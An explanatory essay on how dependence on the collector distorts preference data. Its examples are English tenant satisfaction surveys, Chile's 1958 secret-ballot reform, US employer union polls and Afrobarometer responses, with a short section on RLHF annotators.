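# Preference data from people who depend on the party collecting it

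## What an answer can show when the person asking has power over you

Preference data record what people say they want, in forms such as survey answers, votes, ratings, and choices between two options. Governments use them to set policy, firms to design products, and AI companies to train models. The people who supply the data often depend on whoever collects it. Tenants rate their landlords, workers fill in their employer's questionnaire, benefit claimants talk to researchers from the ministry that pays their benefits, and people who label text for a living follow the instructions of the company that buys the labels. Survey researchers and political philosophers have long asked whether such answers show what respondents value.

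In England, social landlords (councils and housing associations that let homes at low rents) with 1,000 or more homes must ask their tenants every year whether the landlord carried out a repair in the past twelve months. They must then ask those who say yes, "How satisfied or dissatisfied are you with the overall repairs service". The Regulator of Social Housing's *Tenant Satisfaction Measures* sets this wording in its survey requirements and lets a landlord hire a research firm or use its own staff to ask the questions. Suppose a tenant who waited six weeks for a working boiler tells a caller from the landlord's staff that she is "fairly satisfied". She will need the landlord again when the roof leaks or the rent is late, so her answer may reflect that dependence as well as her opinion of the repairs service.

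The landlord records the same two-word answer whichever of three things is true. The tenant may mean it because six weeks seems reasonable to her. She may be angry but see no benefit in saying so. Or years of slow repairs may have taught her to expect nothing better, so her answer is honest but reflects a standard that her situation has lowered.

The *collector* is the party that gathers the preference data, or for whom someone else gathers it, so a landlord who hires a polling firm is still the collector. *Dependence* means that the collector can give or withhold something the respondent needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. A *stated preference* is the answer, vote, rating or label a person gives when asked to choose or judge. Her *values* are the standards she would stand by on reflection, with adequate information and no penalty for saying so. An anonymous questionnaire can remove the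 penalty, but it doesn't supply the reflection or the information.

The Regulator of Social Housing's *Tenant Satisfaction Measures 2024/25* (2025) reports that 78.4% of tenants interviewed by telephone by staff of their landlord or its managing agent were satisfied with the landlord overall, compared with 71.1% of those interviewed by outside contractors. Some tenants may well soften their answers when speaking to someone who works for the landlord. But landlords chose who did the interviews, and only 42 used staff for telephone or face-to-face interviews, while 250 used contractors. Satisfaction is about ten points higher at small landlords than at the largest ones, and it is also high at landlords with a lot of housing for older people. If landlords of those kinds are more likely to have staff make the calls, the gap would appear even if no tenant softened an answer.

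Surveys of social housing tenants in England also provide evidence against a large effect. In the Regulator of Social Housing's *National Tenant Survey* of 2023–24, tenants answered to the regulator instead of their landlord, and 70% were satisfied. The landlords' own surveys found 71% a year later. When the results are split by method, the landlords' figures were lower than the regulator's, at 71% against 77% by telephone and 62% against 68% online. If tenants widely flattered their landlords, the landlords' figures should have been higher. The two exercises may have reached different sorts of tenant, and the regulator advises caution about its split by method. Still, the data are compatible with an effect of a few points when the landlord's staff ask, and show no sign of a large one across the sector.

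### Power that nobody uses

Tenants may soften their answers to a landlord who has never punished a complaint. *Domination and Subordination*, by the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), explains how. In Pettit's account, someone dominates a person's choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if they never do. Interference covers removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire staff for speaking out at election time but chooses to let them talk. The staff can say what they like only by the employer's permission, which the employer can withdraw. Pettit's test of adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without such power giving them good reason for fear or deference.

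The collector could treat a respondent worse for giving an unwelcome answer, and she knows or suspects this. She cannot be sure the collector's goodwill will last, and a pleasant answer takes little effort, so she gives one even though nobody has threatened her. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit wrote that people in this position may escape ill treatment by keeping the powerful "sweet". The encyclopedia's current entry describes a slave who studies his master's temperament, learns to stay on his good side, and so suffers less and less interference. The slave is better off, but his master has as much power over him as before.

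If respondents are good at giving safe answers, the collector will have little to punish, and its clean record will look like proof that candour was safe. Surveys of private renters show what such a record can hide. *Private renters who complain about disrepair…* (2023), from the housing charity Shelter, reports a YouGov poll in which a quarter of England's private renters said they had not asked for repairs or better conditions because they feared eviction. *Renters fearful of speaking up about essential repairs* (2025), published by Michael West Media, describes a survey of more than a thousand Australian renters in which almost seven in ten private tenants worried that asking for repairs might bring a rent increase. Advocacy groups that wanted the problem noticed were involved in both polls, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, a landlord who judged tenants' satisfaction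 by counting repair requests would mistake much of this silence for contentment.

Domination, in Pettit's sense, does not by itself predict how people will answer, because it is a fact about power and people can be wrong about power. Pettit allows that someone may be dominated without knowing it, and that a brave or defiant person may know it and refuse to defer. Answers depend on what the respondent believes. A tenant who wrongly thinks the polling firm will pass her name to the housing office has as much reason to adjust her answer as one who is right about it. A rival account by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which Pettit's paper discusses at length, fits surveys like this better. Kolodny describes subordination, which requires the parties to recognize the difference in power. One sign of it is that the weaker party acts in ways that express fear or gratitude, sincerely or not. A tenant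 who gives a slow repair a generous score would fit this description.

Critics also find Pettit's definition too broad. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the mere capacity to interfere covers far more than domination as it exists in society. A mugger in an alley, for example, has that capacity for a minute or two. Dependence as defined above is narrower, since nobody relies on a mugger for anything. It also comes in degrees, so a tenant with savings and another flat she could rent depends on her landlord much less than a neighbour with neither.

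### How answers and values come apart

*Misreporting* is giving an answer that differs from one's actual preference. The familiar motives are fear of punishment and the wish to please, and both usually push answers towards what the collector wants to hear.

Respondents also misreport to gain something, which can make their answers too negative instead of too positive. English landlords must tell tenants at the start of the survey that their answers will be used to calculate published measures, and the regulator follows up with landlords whose results suggest they are failing. A tenant who thinks a bad score will get the estate new kitchens has a reason to sound angrier than she is. If fearful tenants on the same estate give overly positive answers, the two errors may even cancel out, making the average accurate only by luck.

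Sometimes people's preferences adjust to fit the few options they have. Someone who reports such an *adaptive preference* is not misreporting anything. In the National Tenant Survey, 82% of tenants aged 65 or over were satisfied, against 63% of those aged 35 to 54. Older tenants may get better service, remember worse housing and ask for less, or be politer to interviewers. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, and a promise of anonymity would help only with the politeness.

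Selection can also skew the results, even if tenants answer sincerely and their dependence on the landlord hasn't changed their preferences. Landlords survey only the households that live in their homes now, so they miss tenants who left in disgust or were evicted. The repairs question leaves out more people, because it goes only to tenants whose landlord carried out a repair. In 2024/25 tenants and landlords raised 18.7 million repairs, and one side or the other cancelled more than 2.5 million of them. A tenant whose only request was cancelled isn't asked about satisfaction with repairs, and neither is one who was afraid to request a repair.

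Satisfaction results can depend heavily on who is in the sample. The regulator asked everyone about the handling of anti-social behaviour, and 31% of tenants who had reported it to their landlord were satisfied, compared with 64% of those who had reported nothing. The survey method may matter too. In the London borough of Havering, overall satisfaction was 44.5% in an email survey for 2024 to 2025 and 70.8% in a telephone survey in June 2025, according to the council's *Housing Annual Report*. The council thinks the telephone survey is more representative. It may be, since email surveys can attract people with a grievance. But tenants may also give more favourable answers when they are speaking to a person, and we can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

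People often use three terms for distorted answers interchangeably, but the distortions they describe need different remedies. *Deference* is giving the answer one thinks a more powerful or higher-status person wants, or adopting that person's judgment. For example, a tenant who wanted a bath may tell the landlord's surveyor that a shower would be best, because the surveyor has recommended one. She may be hiding her preference or may have given it up, so deference can be either misreporting or a changed preference.

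*Social desirability bias* is misreporting in order to look good to others, and it can occur even when the person asking has no power over the respondent. The same tenant tells a stranger from a polling firm that she always sorts her recycling because she would rather not sound slovenly, though the stranger can do nothing to her. BMG Research, which ran the National Tenant Survey, attributed the survey's nine-point gap between telephone and online answers to "positive interviewer bias", which probably includes some social desirability bias as well as ordinary courtesy.

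A *demand effect* is a change in answers caused by the respondent's guess about what the study is meant to show. If a caller begins by saying that the landlord wants to know how far its new booking app has improved repairs, tenants can work out that an improvement is the expected answer, and some will give it. The regulator's survey requirements guard against this by fixing the wording and forbidding introductions that lead tenants towards a point of view, but these rules would not help a tenant who is afraid of the landlord.

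### A small model of a shaded answer

A little algebra shows what misreporting does to data. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. A respondent must choose a score r between 0 and 10. Her values support the score v, and she thinks the collector wants c. She picks the r that minimises

(r − v)² + λ(r − c)²

The first term is her discomfort at saying something she does not think. The second is her discomfort at disappointing the collector, and λ (lambda) is the weight she gives to it. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 2(r − v) + 2λ(r − c) = 0, which gives

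r = (v + λc) / (1 + λ)

Her report is a weighted average of what she thinks (v) and what she believes the collector wants to hear (c). With v = 3, c = 9 and λ = 0.5, she reports (3 + 4.5)/1.5 = 5, two points above her real view. With λ = 0 she reports 3, and as λ grows her answer approaches 9. The model also covers misreporting for gain, if c stands for the score she thinks will benefit her most. With the same v and λ, a tenant who believes that a score of zero would get her a new kitchen reports (3 + 0)/1.5 = 2.

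The collector sees only the 5, which could equally come from a frank tenant with v = 5 or from one with v = 4 who cares half as much about pleasing (λ = 0.25). The scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. Someone has to vary λ or c from outside, for example by changing who asks or by hiding who answered.

The distortion is worse when respondents differ in how dependent they are. Suppose a tenant with v = 3 has nowhere else to go, and the weight she gives to pleasing the landlord, λ, is 2. She reports (3 + 18)/3 = 7. Her neighbour has v = 5 and could move out next month, so his λ is 0 and he reports 5. The landlord concludes that she is happier and spends the repair budget on him.

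Surveying more people does not reduce an error that all respondents share. Suppose each person reports their true score plus a shared error of 2 and personal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The average of n reports then has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 with 100 respondents and 0.02 with 10,000. If the true average is 3, the larger survey's average will be within a few hundredths of 5. The collector will be more confident in that result than in the smaller survey's, even though the shared error is still 2.

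England's landlords completed almost 500,000 surveys in 2024/25. The Regulator of Social Housing found that 60.1% of tenants who answered online were satisfied, compared with 80.2% of those who answered by post. Each figure is based on more than 40,000 responses, so if these were simple random samples, chance would account for less than half a point either way. The twenty-point difference must come from who answers by each method, how the method affects their answers, or which landlords use it. Postal surveys had the highest score of any method and involve no interviewer, so kindness to an interviewer cannot be the whole explanation. Inside Housing's *RSH says small annual increase across all TSM scores* reported in November 2026 that average satisfaction was two percentage points higher in the next year's round, a tenth of the gap between post and internet.

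The algebra doesn't show where λ comes from. The part that comes from fear should behave like an expected loss, which is the chance that the collector links an answer to a person and acts on it, multiplied by what that person would lose. The loss is greatest for people in *economic precarity*, whose income is so low or insecure that losing one source of it would do them serious harm. The chance depends on whether the person gives a *traceable answer*, one the collector can link to them. If tracing is impossible, the fear of individual punishment should vanish however much the person could lose, which is the idea behind the secret ballot.

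The Regulator of Social Housing relies on the same reasoning when it tells landlords to protect confidentiality so that tenants feel able to give "honest feedback". Landlords may share identifiable answers only with those who need them to produce the figures, unless the tenant consents or the landlord has another lawful basis for sharing them. But when a landlord's own employee makes the call, that employee hears the answer, and the tenant has to trust the landlord not to pass it on. Anonymity also doesn't remove every source of λ. People defer out of habit and politeness, and they may also fear for the group. For example, workers who think head office will close a plant with poor survey scores have reason to answer more favorably than they feel, even if nobody can tell who filled in which form.

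### Human judgments as training data

AI companies collect preference data on a very large scale, mostly for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people's judgments favour. A language model is first trained to predict text, which makes it fluent but not helpful. The company then has the model write two or more answers to the same request and asks a person which is better. That person may be an ordinary user of the product or an *annotator*, whom the company or a contractor pays to label, rate or compare such material. The company uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which output people will prefer. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An annotator may depend on the company collecting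 the data, directly or through the contractor, for pay and further work, and a user may depend on it for a tool she cannot easily replace.

Comparisons avoid one of the errors above. If an annotator inflates every score by two points, the better answer still wins. But a comparison can be wrong when she thinks the company favours a particular kind of answer. Suppose that, by her own values, answer B is one point better than answer A, but she believes the company would put A three points ahead, and her λ is 0.5. By the formula, her reported scores put A ahead by (−1 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or a third of a point. She marks A as better, and the reward model is trained on that mark just as it would be if she had meant it.

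## Votes and polls taken by landlords and employers

Surveys of tenants differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of dependence. A change in election law comes closer to isolating it, because it can make every vote secret on the same day while voters keep working for the same employers. Chile made such a change in 1958, and the economists Baland and Robinson used it in *Land and Power* (2008) to estimate how much of the right-wing vote in the countryside came from landlords' control of their workers.

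An *inquilino* was a permanent farm worker who lived on a landlord's estate, often in a job passed from father to son. Large landlords usually taught their *inquilinos* to sign their names, because only literate people could register to vote, then registered them and went with them to the polls on election day. Everyone knew about the practice, and in legal disputes over elections, some complainants even cited a local result against the landowner's wishes as evidence of fraud.

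Landlords had power over workers' votes because the job was worth keeping. Most inquilino families thought life on the estate better than migrant labour or the nitrate fields of the northern desert, and the historian Arnold Bauer, whom Baland and Robinson quote, called the threat of expulsion "the most powerful weapon at the landowner's disposal". In Baland and Robinson's model, landlords had a reason unrelated to politics for making the job better than the alternatives. They could see the harvest but not how hard each man had worked, so they paid a premium and dismissed workers whose output was low. They could then threaten to withdraw the premium over a vote as well.

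A follow-up paper on land prices, Baland and Robinson's *The Political Value of Land* (2011), has a simpler version of the argument. Let w be what a worker could earn on his own, R the premium on the estate job, s the value to him of voting for the party he prefers, and p what a party would give him for his vote. If he votes as the landlord tells him, he has w + R. If he gives up the job, he has w + p + s, since he can sell his vote to the party he likes. He obeys when

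R ≥ p + s

With R = 30, p = 5 and s = 10, the worker obeys, and the landlord pays nothing extra for the vote. If a mine opens nearby and cuts R to 12, the threat no longer works. The same condition applies to any job worth much more than the next best one, including some annotators' jobs. An obedient vote also reveals little about s, because with R = 30 and p = 5, a left-wing worker will vote for the right whether s is 1 or 24.

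### One ballot paper for everyone

The threat works only if the landlord can find out how a worker voted. Chile ended open voting in 1925, but each party still printed its own ballots, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Landlords often handed out their chosen party's ballots and took the workers to the polling place. Voting in France was also nominally secret before 1913, but ballots often differed in colour, size or thickness, so election officials could work out a person's vote and tell his landlord or employer.

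Law 12.889 of 31 May 1958 replaced the parties' separate ballots in Chile with a single official ballot that listed every party. During the debate, a Socialist senator, Martones, told the Conservatives that they would have two or three seats without the old law, and they laughed. In Colchagua, a province of large estates that he had mentioned, the right-wing vote fell from 70.2% in 1957 to 22.5% in 1965.

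Those two parliamentary elections were the closest to the farm censuses of 1955 and 1965. Baland and Robinson compared them in the 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities where census and electoral boundaries matched. They split these municipalities into two groups at the median ratio of inquilinos to registered voters.

| Right-wing share of the vote | 1957 | 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
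| Municipalities with more inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Gap | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

The main regression in *Land and Power* compares each municipality with itself over time, which removes lasting local differences. The 2006 working-paper version has the full estimates. In 1957, ten more inquilinos per hundred voters was associated with a right-wing share 4.4 points higher. By 1965 the difference was practically zero (the coefficient is 0.438 for 1957, and the change after the reform is −0.435). Places with many other farm workers, who lacked the inquilinos' tie to an estate, did not lean right in 1957, so rural conservatism alone does not explain the pattern.

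Baland and Robinson write that the difference between localities "completely disappeared", which is a little stronger than some of their figures support. In an unadjusted scatter plot, the slope falls from 0.523 to 0.145 and remains distinguishable from zero. Some of the regressions also give weaker results than the main one. When the economists let each province follow its own trend, add other controls and assume that a constant proportion of inquilinos voted, the estimated drop is 0.156, with a standard error almost as large.

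Reading the table in percentage points can also mislead, because a party that loses the same proportion of its vote everywhere loses the most points in its strongholds. The right lost about half its vote in the municipalities with fewer inquilinos. If it had lost the same proportion in those with more inquilinos, it would have ended at 24.3% there, and the gap would have narrowed to 8.4 points with no change specific to inquilinos. On this reckoning, the secret ballot could explain only about 5.5 of the 14.1 points.

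The 1961 election is better evidence, because the right had not yet collapsed nationally. Between 1957 and 1961, the right's share of the vote fell proportionally more where inquilinos made up more of the farm labour force. In the seven central valley provinces where they made up 19.4%, its average share fell from 46.1% to 35.7%. In the provinces where they made up 11.4%, it fell from 34.2% to 27.6%. In the remaining provinces, where they made up 5.7%, it went from 26.6% to 26.5%.

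### New voters and new parties

The average number of votes per municipality rose from 2,876 in 1957 to 7,248 in 1965, so most 1965 voters may not have voted in 1957. If the new voters were mainly people with no landlord, the inquilinos' share of the vote would fall even if every inquilino kept voting as before.

Dilution would lower the right's share of the vote but not its number of votes, and in the central valley the number fell too. The timing doesn't fit dilution either. Country Studies' *Ibáñez's Second Presidency, 1952-58* describes a rise in registration, from about 11% of the population in the 1940s to 17.5%, that was well under way before the reform. Yet Baland and Robinson found that the link between inquilinos and right-wing votes was equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, even though a populist movement took much of the traditional parties' vote in 1953. Nobody recorded how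 inquilinos voted, however, or how many did, so the economists had to rely on assumptions about how registration was spread across occupations, and they tried several.

The effect of the ballot is harder to separate from that of party organisation. The Christian Democratic Party formed in 1957, moved towards reform in the 1960s and appealed to rural voters. The Communists, officially banned since 1948, became legal again in 1958. Between 1957 and 1961 the combined vote share of the Christian Democrats and the left rose by 14 to 20 points in all three groups of provinces, so some of the shift was national. Before the ballot reform, the Christian Democrats had also done worse in municipalities with many inquilinos than elsewhere, and that disadvantage had disappeared by 1965.

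Landlords had also kept the parties away from their workers. An owner would question anyone seen visiting an inquilino's home and could expel the visitor from the property. Once landlords couldn't check the votes, canvassing these families became worthwhile for the parties. Some inquilinos may therefore have changed their minds after 1958, after hearing new arguments, while others voted for a party they had already preferred. The effect of the reform was smaller in 1961 than in 1965, which fits a mixture of the two, though the national swing of the 1960s could also explain the difference.

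Land prices can be used to check for this control without relying on votes. If landlords profited from controlling votes, whether through money, office or favourable policies, buyers should have paid more for estates with many inquilinos, and that premium should have disappeared when the reform ended party ballots. Baland and Robinson collected 1,117 advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares from the newspaper *El Mercurio*, dated August 1956 to December 1960. After the reform, the average asking price per hectare, adjusted for inflation, fell by 39% in provinces with many inquilinos and by 20% in the others. Using a regression that accounts for farm size, province and time trends, they attribute a fall of about 25% to the loss of political control. In the abstract of the published article, which Bellemare reproduces in *Land and Politics*, the figure is about 26% for areas where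 the inquilino system was predominant.

The exact figure is less certain than the direction. The data are asking prices, and the economists had to estimate weekly inflation from annual indices while prices were rising fast. They also tried to value the votes directly, using what parties had paid for votes in the towns in 1915. By that method, the inquilinos' own votes were worth between 3.7% and 13.2% of a large farm's price, and the estimate reached 25% only when they also counted the votes of spouses or the rest of the workforce. Fear of land redistribution could also have depressed prices, but the president elected in 1958 was a Conservative with no such programme, and the stock market rose slightly after his victory. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because landowners might have looked further ahead than one presidency.

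### What people say in front of the landlord

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James C. Scott distinguished the *public transcript*, what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the *hidden transcript*, what they say among themselves out of earshot. Scott thought scholars had too often mistaken the public transcript for consent. A worker will take off his hat to his landlord in the same way whether he believes in the landlord's right to rule or is biding his time.

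Before 1958 an inquilino voted with his landlord looking on, so his vote belonged to the public transcript. If the inquilinos had adopted their landlords' politics, a new kind of ballot paper would have made little difference. The fall in the right's vote by 1961, concentrated in the provinces with the most inquilinos, suggests that much of their support for the right was misreporting. But municipalities with many inquilinos came to vote much like the others, and no further to the left. The results show that landlords lost influence over the vote, but not that hidden support for socialism was widespread in the countryside.

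The hidden transcript can also misrepresent preferences. Scott pointed out that it has its own audience, and a farm worker who praised the landlord among his friends might suffer for it. A polling booth has no audience, so a secret ballot protects the voter from his workmates as well as his employer. But as Baland and Robinson note, an employer can still punish what he can see, such as joining a union or going to a demonstration. Survey researchers who cannot offer a polling booth have used list experiments and randomised response, which also hide each person's answer from the interviewer.

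### A signed poll on a road job

American employers sometimes ask their workers whether they want a union. In *International Union of Operating Engineers, Local 49 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1965), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an employer's poll with many defects. In August 1963 a union organiser told Struksnes Construction, a firm building a road in North Dakota, that he represented 20 of its men. At the end of a shift, the firm's president, Christ Struksnes, took round a sheet of paper with a question on whether the men wanted him to bargain with the union and sign a contract with it. Below the question were the words "please sign your name and answer yes or no". His two foremen took the sheet to the men he had missed.

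Of the 26 workers in the group that the union wanted to represent, 24 signed the sheet, nine for "yes" and fifteen for "no". One refused. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the law on unions, found that 14 of the 26 were union members. Even if every "yes" came from a member, five members did not sign "yes". Only two men left the sheet unsigned, so at least three members must have signed "no".

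Fear would explain that, and so would the conditions of the job. The work would last only about three months, some men were getting 56 hours a week before the winter freeze, and they worried that a union contract would reduce their hours. The judges accepted that the men might have voted sincerely. The men may also have joined the union for reasons other than wanting a contract on this job. The signed sheet can't show which motive a man had, because a frightened man and a man who wanted the overtime would have written the same word.

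A divided NLRB panel had dismissed the complaint in 1964 because it thought Struksnes was merely checking the union's claim, "however inartfully". The appeals court voted two to one to set that order aside and asked the board to work out at least minimal standards. The dissenting judge thought the board's choice was reasonable and the court should have left it alone.

On 26 June 1967 the NLRB responded with five safeguards. Unless an employer observes all of them, a poll is normally unlawful.

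| Safeguard | Error it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose is to test a union's claim to majority support | Fear that the employer is looking for union supporters to punish | Workers cannot see the employer's motive |
| The employer tells the workers this purpose | Wrong guesses about why he is asking | A demand effect, since workers may infer that he doubts the claim |
| The employer promises no reprisals | The penalty that workers expect for candour | Workers who do not believe him |
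| The ballot is secret | Traceable answers | Fear for the whole group, such as a closure after a "yes" |
| The employer has committed no unfair labour practices and created no coercive atmosphere | Fear left by earlier threats | Lawful persuasion, habit and deference |

Secrecy is also weaker in small groups. If all 26 men in a group vote no, the employer knows how each of them voted, even if he folded the papers carefully.

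In August 1966, Jerry Berggren, the president of a Nebraska paving company, had an Episcopal minister run a secret ballot on whether employees wanted a union. No managers were in the room, and employees handed out and counted the papers. Before the vote, Berggren gave a speech about how hard a strike would be on the workers. Seven of about 35 voted for a union. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Harry F. Berggren & Sons, Inc* (1969), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, found that the poll met every safeguard except the third, a promise against reprisals, and held it unlawful for that reason. Judge Blackmun dissented on this point, arguing that a neutral minister and a secret ballot were assurance enough, while spoken words could be "hollow".

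Blackmun was probably right about the words. Two weeks after the ballot, the company dismissed five men because it suspected them of supporting the union, a finding that all three judges upheld. The court saw no evidence beyond suspicion that the dismissals were connected with the poll. The company did not need the ballots to find suspects, because a foreman knew that organisers were recruiting at the men's work site. A promise from Berggren would have satisfied the third safeguard but been worthless. The ballot kept each man's answer secret, but the company could still watch what else the men did at work. Pettit's point about power that depends on an employer's goodwill applies here, although in this case the employer also used that power.

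None of the safeguards gives a worker time to think. The Eighth Circuit quoted two NLRB members who had objected in an earlier case that an employer's question forces people to take a position whether or not they have had a chance to weigh the arguments. The employer also has some choice over when to ask. Ogden's *The Use of Struksnes Polls to Test Majority Status*, a 1979 memo to consultants, called it natural for an employer to want to test the employee support on which a union's power rests. An employer who expects to win has more reason to hold a poll than one who expects to lose, so the polls that take place may overstate opposition to unions even if every vote is sincere.

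Medical research ethics and data protection law also treat consent as suspect when the person giving it depends on the party asking for it. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki tells doctors to be particularly cautious when a potential research subject depends on them, and to have someone independent of that relationship seek consent. Recital 43 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, says that consent should not justify processing personal data where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority.

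### Whether the standard still holds

The NLRB's guidance for employers, *Election-related content*, still sets out the Struksnes safeguards. When a company already has a union, the board also requires the employer to have good reason to doubt that most workers still support the union before polling them. *Brief for the National Labor Relations Board*, filed with the Supreme Court in *Allentown Mack*, defended this requirement partly on the ground that a poll can itself make workers doubt the union. If so, even a secret poll can change the preference it is supposed to measure. *Employer Postcertification Polls to Determine Union Support*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues instead that properly conducted polls help employees choose freely. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted the requirement as rational but found that the board had misapplied it in *Allentown Mack*.

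The legal basis for the safeguards is weaker than the guidance suggests. Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a ruling of 6 March 2026 in which the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that the NLRB cannot make general rules while deciding individual cases. The board made the Struksnes rule that way, even though an appeals court had reminded it in 1965 that it could issue formal regulations instead. The 2026 ruling concerned a different NLRB decision and left Struksnes in place, but employers in those four states now have an argument for ignoring the safeguards.

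## Surveys that respondents believe come from the government

Chilean farm workers knew that the landlord was watching them vote, but people who answer a survey often have to guess who will see their answers, and many guess wrong. Afrobarometer, a research network that no government runs, polls people across Africa about politics. Its interviewers say that they work for an independent research organisation and do not represent the government or any party. At the end of the interview, which lasts about an hour, they ask, "Who do you think sent us to do this interview?" *Does sensitivity bias lead respondents to misreport their level of trust* (Marfouk, Sarvaš and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2016–2018 round, 32% of about 44,000 respondents named Afrobarometer and 30% named the government. Another 1% said God, and 13% did not know.

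When some respondents mistakenly believe a survey comes from the government, researchers can estimate how that belief affects answers. Everyone surveyed in a country hears the same questions from the same organisation, but some think it is the state, which could punish them or cut off their benefits. If those people praise the president more than their neighbours do, the difference may show how much the belief changes their answers.

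In *The autocratic bias* (2022), the political scientist Marcus Tannenberg made this comparison for more than 228,000 respondents in 37 countries. Suspecting that the survey came from the government was associated with a substantial bias in answers about trust, approval and corruption in the more autocratic countries, but not in the more democratic ones. Regime type showed no systematic influence on answers to innocuous questions.

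*The autocratic trust bias* (Tannenberg 2017), an earlier version with about 140,000 respondents, gives detailed effect sizes. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of those who thought the government had sent the interviewer said they trusted President Alpha Condé "a lot", compared with 31% of the others. The overall figure was 45%, so if the whole gap came from misreporting by the first group, the poll overstated strong trust in Condé by 14 percentage points. In Ghana, a much more democratic country, the gap between the two groups was four points.

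The pattern also changed within countries as politics changed. Kenya had no significant gap in 2003 or 2005. After the violence that followed the 2007 election, in which about 1,300 people died, respondents who suspected the government was behind the survey were 12 points more likely to report a lot of trust in the president, holding age, education, poverty and similar characteristics constant. In Madagascar, a large gap had appeared by 2012, after an unconstitutional change of president, but it was no longer significant once democracy had partly recovered. Sudan was an exception. It was among the most repressive countries in the data, yet people there who suspected the government was behind the survey reported less trust in President al-Bashir than others did.

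Respondents who suspected that the government was behind the survey were no more likely to refuse a question or say "don't know". Tannenberg suggests that a refusal can itself look disloyal, so a frightened person picks the safest answer instead. To check whether these respondents were simply more trusting in general, Tannenberg also looked at their trust in neighbours and relatives. Suspicion had no effect on this trust in the large 2012 round, though it did in an earlier, smaller round.

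Isani and Schlipphak (2022), in *Who is asking?*, used the 2014–2016 round, with about 54,000 respondents in 36 countries. The share who named the government ran from 5% in Liberia to 58% in Swaziland. The researchers combined trust in the president, parliament and local government into a score from 0 to 9. With other characteristics held at their averages, respondents who named the government were a little over three percentage points, or about a third, more likely to score a 9. The association was strongest for the president and weakest for local government, which is consistent with respondents fearing the most powerful office most. But it did not differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, contrary to Tannenberg's main finding. Either people in democracies are also afraid, or something other than fear explains some of the gap.

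### Suspicion is not randomly assigned

Respondents were not randomly assigned to think that the government had sent the interviewer, so those who thought so may already have differed from the rest in how much they trusted the president. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of ruling-party supporters trust the president a lot but only 20% of other people do. If supporters make up half of those who think the government sent the interviewer and 30% of the rest, there will be an eight-point gap in reported trust (40% against 32%) even if everyone answers candidly.

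Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2019), in *‘Fear of the State’ in governance surveys?*, studied eight countries: Benin, Burundi, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali and Uganda. Respondents who named the government as the survey's sponsor had less schooling and less access to news media than other respondents. They were also more likely to be women, to live in the countryside and to support the ruling party. In Burundi, the difference in support for the ruling party was 15 points.

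In the 2016–2018 data, 53% of people who named the government as the survey's sponsor trusted the ruling party somewhat or a lot, against 41% of those who named Afrobarometer. When Marfouk and colleagues controlled for social and economic differences, this 12-point gap shrank to about six points. They also found that people who named some other sponsor, or could not name one, reported less trust in both the ruling party and the opposition than people who named Afrobarometer, which fear of the government does not explain.

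Party support is particularly difficult to control for. If researchers leave it out, they can mistake real differences of opinion for the effects of fear. But a frightened person may also claim to support the ruling party, so including it can remove some of the misreporting they want to measure. Calvo and colleagues left it out of their matching for this reason, and Tannenberg left out other politically sensitive answers.

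Tannenberg's best reply is that suspicious respondents differ from others in much the same ways in democracies and autocracies. For example, they are slightly poorer in both, by a similar amount. If these differences produced the gap, it should appear under both kinds of regime. This is reasonable, but it assumes that poverty or rural life affects opinions equally under both. Some villagers may think well of the president because their only news comes from state radio, which would not apply where they have several stations to choose from.

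Calvo and colleagues compared answers to 21 questions about democracy, trust in institutions and corruption. When they matched respondents who suspected the survey came from the government with others of similar age, sex, education and area, most of the differences within single countries were no longer significant. They concluded that there was no systematic bias, but in the eight countries together, trust in the president was still 0.21 points higher on a four-point scale among those who suspected the government. The gap was 0.63 in Benin and 0.51 in Mali. The standard errors for single countries were between about 0.14 and 0.21, so even if the true gap had been 0.21 in every country, most of the separate tests would have missed it.

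Their second comparison avoids the problem of who becomes suspicious. National statistics offices, which are part of the state, had asked similar questions of nearly 100,000 people in the same eight countries. Both surveys used random national samples, so respondents did not choose who would interview them. If people flatter the state, they should give its interviewers more positive answers. In 46% of the comparisons between the two surveys, people gave the state's interviewers more negative answers. Their answers were more positive in 41% and did not differ significantly in the rest.

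Results varied widely across the eight countries. In Cameroon, one of the less democratic countries, people gave the state's interviewers more negative answers on 84% of the questions, and the two surveys took place at almost the same time. In Burundi, people gave the state's interviewers more positive answers on 81% of the questions, but the surveys were about a year apart and political violence had eased in between.

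These results count against a large bias that always favours the government, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. About 47% of the Afrobarometer respondents in these countries already thought the government was asking. If that belief raises a score by some amount, and everyone interviewed by the statistics office holds it, the two surveys will differ by only 53% of that amount. The surveys also asked about free speech differently. Afrobarometer asked how free "you" are to say what you think, while the statistics offices asked whether the country respects freedom of expression. In Benin, the most democratic of the eight, the odds of a more satisfied answer about democracy were twenty times as high in the state survey, although the wording was the same. Fear is unlikely to explain such a difference, which suggests that the surveys were not comparable in some other way. The researchers also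 had some stake in the result, because their unit gave technical support to the state surveys.

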